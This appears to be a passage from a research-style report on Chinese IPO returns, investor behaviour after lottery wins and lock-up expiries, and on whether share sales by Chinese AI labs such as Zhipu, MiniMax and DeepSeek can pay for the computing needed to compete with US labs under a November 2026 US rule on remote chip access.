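Gains have grown since these studies. In 2025 the 90 new listings outside the small Beijing exchange rose 227% on average, according to the University of Florida's *Number of Offerings and Average First-day Returns on Chinese IPOs, 1990-2025*. Bloomberg's weighted average for 2026 was even higher. In an undergraduate thesis at NYU Shanghai, Shi (2025) finds that gains on the STAR Market and its Shenzhen counterpart, ChiNext, rose after regulators tightened approvals in August 2023. Shi treats a larger gain as a sign of a better company, but a shortage of new shares would also raise gains.

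First-day losses have been rare. While price caps applied, only 1.2% of mainland IPOs fell on their first day, compared with 15% in the United States. Investors usually respond by applying for nearly every new share, according to Xiang (2025), another NYU Shanghai thesis.

### How later buyers fare

Jay Ritter's 1991 study of American IPOs is the usual starting point for research on long-run returns. Ritter measured the three-year returns of 1,526 companies that listed between 1975 and 1984, starting from the first day's closing price. Their shares returned 34% on average, against 62% for comparable older companies.

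Qian and colleagues made a similar comparison for China, matching each new share with established companies of similar market value and similar price relative to net assets. New shares that listed between 1995 and 2018 lagged their matches by 6.5 percentage points after one year and 7.1 after three.

STAR shares listed in 2019 and 2020 did much worse. On average, they lagged the older shares they were matched with by 15.5 percentage points after three months, 21.2 after six months and 28 after a year. But these companies all listed within about 18 months of each other, so one bad spell for technology shares could have hurt most of them. The shares weren't matched by industry, so the comparison doesn't correct for this.

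Performance depends heavily on the year of listing. Over three years, companies that listed in 2012 beat the companies they were matched with by 60 points, while those that listed in 2018 lagged by 45 points.

In a sample of 850 IPOs from 2009 to 2012, a doubling of the retail subscription multiple was associated with a return about 5 percentage points lower for later buyers over the following year, while heavy demand from institutions was associated with higher returns. Applicants at that time had to deposit the full price of the shares they requested, so the finding can't be applied to Unitree's multiple.

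The later buyers were mostly small investors themselves. Qian and colleagues had trading records for 783 Shenzhen IPOs from the same period. On the first day, retail investors bought shares equal to 68% of the free float and institutions bought less than 3%. Among institutions that had bid in an IPO and received no shares, only 2.3% bought them on the exchange at the market price within six months. Most of the people who bought CXMT on its first morning were probably small investors too.

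A company's growth may also slow after it lists. Fei, Hege and Jia (2026), in *IPO Reform and Venture Capital*, found that before their IPOs, STAR companies' annual revenue growth was about 112 percentage points higher than that of companies on other mainland boards. Afterward the gap was only 9 or 10 points. Venture-backed STAR companies had larger first-day gains than the others but did no better in the long run.

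That slowdown is partly because small sales are easier to double than large ones. Zhipu is an exception, as its growth sped up in the half-year after its IPO.

The closest precedents for the AI labs are the loss-making companies on the STAR Market. Of the 54 that had listed with a label marking them as unprofitable, 22 had fallen below their IPO price by mid-2025, according to Caixin Global's *China Reopens the Door for Loss-Making Tech Startups to Go Public* (2025). Investors who bought those shares above the IPO price on the first day had lost even more.

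Events in 2026 only partly fit this record. Unitree's fall in August fits it well. On 3 December, MiniMax's price was 62% below its first-day close, but Zhipu's was still three times its IPO price. A group's average return can hide differences that large, and a few big winners can account for most of it.

### What winning does to people

Because chance decides who wins the IPO lottery, researchers can use it to study the effect of a lucky gain. *Does good luck make people overconfident?* (Gao, Shi and Zhao, 2021) does this with Shanghai's lottery. A 2018 version by Gao and colleagues used the exchange's account records for people who won shares between June 2014 and September 2016. It matched each winner with a non-winner who had a portfolio of similar size and traded about as much, and it excluded trades in the new shares.

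Winners and non-winners both had an average turnover of 365% in the three months before the IPO, which means they replaced their whole portfolio more than three times. In the three months afterward, turnover rose to 411% among winners and 383% among non-winners. Winning therefore added about 28 percentage points, or 33 after adjusting for wealth and market returns.

The extra trading lost money. Winners' portfolios returned 1 to 2 percentage points less over those three months, or 3,700 to 7,500 yuan on the average portfolio of 374,000 yuan. The average win was about 15,700 yuan, so winners may have lost between a quarter and a half of it. Another figure in the paper, around 30,000 yuan for the average win, would roughly halve that share.

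Gao and colleagues conclude that luck made the winners overconfident. Greater wealth is an unlikely explanation, because the results were much the same for investors with more than 5 million yuan of shares, for whom the prize was too small to matter. The comparison is not quite a pure experiment, because people with more shares can enter more numbers in the exchange's random draw, and matching corrects for this only approximately. The study period also includes the boom and crash of 2015, when trading was unusually heavy.

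Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2015), in *The Effects of Experience on Investor Behavior*, studied 54 similar lotteries in India, held between 2007 and 2012 with 1.5 million investors. People who won shares that then rose became more likely to apply for other IPOs. They also traded more and moved more of their money into the same industry.

Some Indian shares fell after listing, which almost never happened in the Chinese sample. In *Learning from noise* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2021), people who won shares that then fell traded less afterward than people who had won nothing. They had been just as lucky in the draw as people whose shares rose, so the profit or loss, rather than the win itself, apparently changed their behavior. The researchers' preferred explanation is that people treat a random profit as evidence of their investing ability.

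Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai (2017), in *Endowment Effects in the Field*, found that Indian winners were more likely than losers to own the shares one, six and even 24 months later, although losers could have bought them on the exchange. The heavy first-day selling by CXMT's winners doesn't contradict this, because even if half of them sold at once, a far higher proportion of winners than of losers would still have owned the shares.

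These findings probably apply well to the CXMT lottery. Its winning rate was 0.47%, close to the 0.48% average in the Chinese study. The average winning account gained about 45,000 yuan, about three times the 15,700 yuan of a decade earlier, and the effects found in India varied with the size of the gain. Several million people most likely traded their other shares more in the autumn of 2026 and earned somewhat less from them.

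### How a small free float can raise a price

Harrison Hong, José Scheinkman and Wei Xiong published a model of free float in 2006, with the American internet bubble in mind. In the model, investors disagree about a company's value, and those who think the price is too high can't sell the shares short.

Suppose optimists think a share is worth 100 yuan and pessimists think it is worth 40. Neither group wants too much money in one company, so each buys another million shares for every yuan the price falls below its estimate. At any price above 40 yuan, the pessimists buy nothing.

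| Shares in the free float | Price without short selling | Price with short selling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 90 yuan | 65 yuan |
| 40 million | 60 yuan | 50 yuan |
| 80 million | 30 yuan | 30 yuan |

With 10 million shares available, the optimists can hold them all and will pay 90 yuan. When the float grows to 40 million, they will buy them all only at 60 yuan. At 80 million, the price has to fall to 30 yuan. At that price, the optimists hold 70 million shares and the pessimists hold 10 million. The price has dropped by two-thirds, although nobody has changed their mind about the company. Short selling brings the price down earlier because the pessimists can act on their opinion.

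In the full model, optimists have a reason to pay even more than they think a share is worth, because they might resell it at a higher price. If an optimist values a share at 100 yuan and sees a one-in-four chance of selling it next month for 120, the share is worth 105 yuan to that person. A small float makes such a resale easier, because the next buyer has fewer shares to absorb. The model also predicts that the price will fall when a lock-up ends, even if everyone knows the date, partly because investors have to guess how much insiders will sell.

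Pénasse, Renneboog and Scheinkman (2020), in *When a Master Dies*, tested the idea on art, where an artist's early death permanently limits the supply of new works. After such deaths, prices rose by 54.7% and sales volume by 63.2%. The result supports the model, though a death may also attract attention to an artist, and paintings earn no profits that could anchor their price.

Zhipu nearly met the model's assumptions in June 2026. Hong Kong allows short selling, but less than 4% of Zhipu's shares could trade, which left few to borrow. MiniMax's fall when its lock-up ended also fits the model, but Zhipu's rise on the day its own lock-up ended is harder to explain.

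### What usually happens when a lock-up ends

*The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (Field and Hanka, 2001) examined 1,948 American lock-ups, which typically lasted 180 days. Over the three days around the expiry, the shares returned 1.5% less than expected. Trading volume rose permanently by 40%. Both effects were much larger at companies backed by venture capital, because venture capitalists sold more aggressively than managers did.

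It is odd that such a predictable fall persists. In CNNMoney's *Be wary of IPO lockup end* (2000), the two researchers explained that trading on it wasn't normally profitable, because the gap between buying and selling prices was larger than the fall, even before commissions. They were more surprised that people kept buying just before the lockup ended.

MiniMax's 18% fall in a day was 12 times the American average of 1.5%, perhaps partly because early backers owned most of the released shares. But an average effect that small can't be detected in one or two companies. If a share's daily changes have a standard deviation of 6%, its price will often move by 10% over three days by chance. Researchers would need about 190 lock-up expiries of such shares to distinguish a 1.5% effect from chance with reasonable confidence.

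The Shenzhen records are a better guide to the CXMT shares that institutions can sell from late January 2027. In those 783 IPOs, institutions sold 35% of their allotment on the first day they could and 55% within the first week. At that rate they would sell about 840 million CXMT shares in a week, almost a fifth of the original free float. They might sell more, because Qian and colleagues found that institutions sold faster after larger first-day gains.

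### Who lost money in the bubble of 2014 and 2015

IPO studies leave out most of what small investors own. *Wealth redistribution in bubbles and crashes* (An, Lou and Shi, 2022) uses official account records from Shanghai to measure what households gained and lost by trading during the boom and crash of 2014 and 2015. The 0.5% of households with the most money in shares gained 250 billion yuan from the bottom 85%, equal to 30% of what each group's shares were worth at the start. At that rate, a small investor who began with 50,000 yuan of shares would have lost 15,000 by trading.

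The size of the loss depends heavily on market conditions. An and colleagues found that the returns of the largest and smallest investors differed by only 1% to 3% in the calmer years from 2012 to 2014.

An estimated loss of 30% is probably too high for 2026. Investors had borrowed less relative to the size of the market than in 2015, and the main Shanghai index fell by only 6.4% in July. The people most at risk were probably those who opened their first accounts in early 2026, rather than the wealthier CXMT applicants.

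### When a very high price can be reasonable

Economists who believe markets price shares efficiently argue, with good reason, that a high price may reflect a small chance of enormous success rather than a bubble.

If Zhipu had a 5% chance of becoming worth 8 trillion yuan and would otherwise be worth 100 billion, a fair price for the whole company, ignoring interest, would be 495 billion yuan, almost exactly its market value at the start of September. The buyer would have a 95% chance of losing about 80%, and the price would then look absurd even though it had been fair.

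By the same arithmetic, if a rival's new model cut the chance of success from 5% to 2%, the fair value would fall by 48% to 258 billion yuan. The drop in Zhipu's share price after the release of Kimi K3 could therefore have been a sensible response to the news.

The reply is weaker for a large group of companies. If each of the 215 STAR companies had a 5% chance of great success, about 11 would have succeeded, and their gains should have made up for the others' losses. Instead, the group lagged by 28 points in a year.

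A defender could say that success is even rarer. If each company had a one in 500 chance, there would be a 65% probability that none of the 215 succeeded. But for prices to fall that far, investors would have had to lose much of their hope within a year, which seems too soon for young technology companies. A small chance of success also doesn't explain why prices should depend on how many shares can trade. The argument fits Zhipu better than CXMT, whose value depends mostly on how long memory prices stay high.

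## Sums compared: can share sales pay for competition with US labs?

The money that Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek are known to have raised in 2026 comes to little more than a third of the value of the shares that Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, sold in its IPO. The Chinese labs certainly wanted money, and news reports often explain the listings as fundraising for a race with American developers. Shen's story on Shanghai's new rules, for example, had "cash-hungry AI labs racing against US" in its headline.

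### Money raised, sought and spent

Anthropic went public on 19 November in the largest IPO on record, selling 980 million shares at $83 each for about $81 billion (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The table converts the Chinese figures at about 7.8 Hong Kong dollars and 6.8 yuan to the US dollar.

| Company | What the sum is | Billion dollars | Share of Anthropic's IPO |
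|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Hong Kong IPO, January | 0.6 | Under 1% |
| Zhipu | Hong Kong placing, July | 4.0 | 5% |
| MiniMax | Hong Kong IPO, January | 0.7 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax | New shares and convertible bonds, July | 2.0 | 2.5% |
| Moonshot | Planned Hong Kong IPO, August report | 3 (later up to 5) | 4% (6%) |
| DeepSeek | Private round, June | 7.4 | 9% |
| DeepSeek | Private round, October | 15 | 18% |
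| Anthropic | IPO, November | 81 | 100% |
| Zhipu | Research spending, yearly rate in early 2026 | 0.6 | Under 1% |
| MiniMax | Research spending, yearly rate in early 2026 | 0.6 | Under 1% |
| ByteDance | Capital spending budget, 2026 | 29 | 36% |

None of the four Chinese labs publishes a computing budget. The nearest substitute at Zhipu and MiniMax is research spending, though that includes staff pay. ByteDance's budget covers all its capital spending, most of it presumably for data centers. That budget is about equal to the total the three labs raised, so they would struggle to match ByteDance, their biggest rival at home, let alone their American rivals.

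DeepSeek's private investors, including its founder, supplied three-quarters of the roughly $30 billion. The stock market supplied about $7.4 billion to Zhipu and MiniMax. Less than a fifth of that came from their IPOs, and the rest came from what they sold in July. Listing therefore helped them financially mainly by letting them sell more shares later, which raises much less money when the price is low.

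Zhipu was worth about $21 billion at its closing price on 3 December. If it issued new shares equal to 5% of the company at that price, it would raise about $1 billion, compared with nearly $5 billion at July's placing price. Anthropic raised its $81 billion by selling a similar stake.

### Is money the limit?

A single large training run costs less than a reader might expect from these sums. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train. Fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish added that many took far fewer, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

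Renting an Nvidia B300 chip cost $7.19 an hour on 24 November, according to an index cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 28 million chip-hours and costs $200 million. Zhipu's July share placing would pay for 20 such runs.

But the final training run is only part of the cost. The analyst Gregory Allen told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's estimate of $5.576 million for an earlier model left out hundreds of preliminary experiments, the later fine-tuning and the cost of running the model for users. A successful model also needs more chips after release than an unsuccessful one.

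Moonshot paused new subscriptions in July and reserved all its available computing for existing subscribers while it expanded capacity "at full speed", according to Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions*. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, connected the pause with China's wider chip problems. The pause is weak evidence of those problems, because a sudden rush of users can overwhelm even a company with plenty of money and legal access to any chip.

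钛媒体's *Kimi K3爆火引发“算力荒”，“不着急上市”的杨植麒急了？* asked whether the computing shortage had made Moonshot's founder want to list sooner. The shortage may have added some urgency, but Moonshot had already talked to banks about an IPO before the rush.

Zhipu is a better test. It raised $4 billion in July, enough to cover years of losses at its current rate, and still missed its November target for its next flagship model, GLM-5.5. DeepSeek reportedly turned away some would-be investors in September. A lack of money doesn't appear to be holding either lab back at the moment. MiniMax has less cash and a bond to repay in 2027, so it is more likely to run short.

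But a lab's cash can last a long time partly because the lab can't buy the chips it wants. Zhipu's $4 billion would rent about 64,000 B300s for one year at November's price, while $81 billion would rent about 1.3 million. If Chinese labs could rent as many chips as they liked, money would soon limit them again.

### The November rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese labs could still rent those chips, including Nvidia's, in other countries such as Malaysia, because US export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, gave this advice in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

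A new rule narrowed this opening on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out how it works:

- **Who needs a license.** Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs one if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is based there, so renting through a foreign subsidiary doesn't help.
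- **How much is significant.** The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Data centers that share work over a network count as one.
- **Existing customers.** Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. Otherwise they risk restrictions on their future chip supplies.

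Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. If an H100 does 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would need more than ten years to complete 10²⁶ operations, and would complete about 2% of that total in three months. That many chips are enough for experiments or for serving a modest number of customers, but not for training a leading model.

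Labs can apply for licenses, but they probably won't get many. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the restrictions are meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users. ByteDance and Alibaba may be able to keep some overseas capacity under this exemption, but it doesn't cover Zhipu's or Moonshot's model training.

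The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except those for American companies. Its terms could still change because the bureau is taking comments until 19 January. Morrison Foerster adds that the bureau made "contestable" assertions about whether earlier rentals were legal. A lab preparing a prospectus may have to warn investors about those assertions.

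### What the rule could do to the labs' models

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that it expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K3 came out in July 2026, so its successor would arrive in mid-2027 or later instead of January. Moonshot reportedly wants to list in the first quarter of 2027, and with that delay it might have to sell its shares without a new model to show investors.

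This forecast is plausible because Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly crucial to developing K3. But it assumes a complete loss of access, which had not happened by early December. Moonshot could get licenses, find chips inside China or rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centers, though training one large model across them would be hard.

Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person blamed the first delay, which the chip rule didn't cause, partly on American safeguards against distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one. Zhipu then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

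Rental prices also suggest that access matters more than money. The hourly price of a B300 fell 7% between the end of October and 24 November, just as the new rule was cutting Chinese labs off from those chips. The labs could have afforded slightly more computing than before if data centers had still been free to supply it.

Chinese chips are the main alternative. Meituan says it trained LongCat-2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, entirely on them. George Chen of the consultancy the Asia Group told Gordon that a Chinese lab could buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. A lab's money would then buy more chips, but ten local chips may not perform as well as ten from Nvidia. The November rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made abroad.

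### The case that methods matter more

If better methods count for more than spending, Chinese labs might keep up with much less money and fewer chips. Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better ways of designing and training models, had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computing Anthropic's models took to train. This is unusually good support for the argument, because Anthropic has far more computing power than any of the Chinese labs.

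US chip limits have given Chinese labs a strong reason to look for such methods. One expert told the German broadcaster DW that the limits forced them to be "more creative and efficient". Kimi K3 came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 at less than a third of the price. In one week in July, Chinese models accounted for 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers many models. OpenRouter's users are probably more price-conscious than most companies, but they are experienced buyers and evidently found the models good enough for much of their work.

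Low prices are weaker evidence of cheap training because they mainly reflect the cost of running a finished model and how much profit the developer is willing to give up. Gordon reports that Chinese labs accept lower margins to win customers. DeepSeek's reported margins suggest that its running costs are low, but Zhipu's are too thin to show whether its costs are low too.

Low prices also leave less money for the next model. At July's prices, Anthropic had to sell 20 trillion output tokens on Fable to earn $1 billion, while DeepSeek would have had to sell about 1,150 trillion on V4-Pro, or 57 times as many. Serving that many tokens takes chips, even when each answer is cheap to produce. Because the models are open-weight, other companies can also serve them and keep the revenue.

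Better methods don't remove the need for computing either. Kaplan still called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress in methods as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. In this model, a lab with the same labor and a tenth of the computing would progress about 35% as fast, and would need 6.6 times as much labor to make up the difference. The exponents, and therefore these figures, are rough estimates.

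Some methods also work better at a larger scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which the same technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. A lab with few chips would gain little from learning such a technique.

Some of the Chinese labs' efficiency may also come from distilling American models. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argued in June that distillation saves Chinese developers computing power because the training data is generated on American computers. CNAS was arguing for action against the practice, but the reported delay to GLM-5.5 fits its account. Better methods probably explain how Chinese labs got so close with so little, but they are a less reliable way to keep up if the labs lose rented chips and distillation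 at the same time.

### What else a listing is for

An IPO lets early backers sell their shares, which Chinese funds needed to do. Caixin reported in May that reopened IPO channels had restored investors' hopes of selling, but that fund managers were still seeking about 2.5 times as much money as their backers would supply. A fund that has returned cash from one startup finds it easier to raise money for the next. At MiniMax, early holders appear to have been the main sellers when the first lock-up ended. This is a much weaker reason for DeepSeek to list, because its commercial investors reportedly accepted a five-year lock-up.

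Listed shares also help a lab pay its staff. If researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, as Tadepalli's model implies, keeping researchers matters more to a Chinese lab than to an American one. Keeping staff remains the best explanation for DeepSeek's plan to list.

State policy, such as the reopening of Shanghai to loss-making companies, explains the timing of the listings better than the companies' wish to list does. Official support for chipmakers may eventually help the labs more than their own listings. The chipmaker CXMT alone raised nearly $10 billion, more than Zhipu and MiniMax raised from all their share sales combined. But new chip factories take years to build.

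Judging by Zhipu and MiniMax's plans for their IPO money, the best-supported reason for their share sales is still to pay for research. They need to spend so much partly because they compete with American labs, but share sales of this size can't pay for as much computing as those labs use.

Moonshot's need for IPO money is less clear. It needed more computing power in July, but it reportedly raised over $3.5 billion privately that month, more than the $3 billion it was then said to want from an IPO. More cash would be useful, but an IPO would also give its many investors a way to sell their shares.
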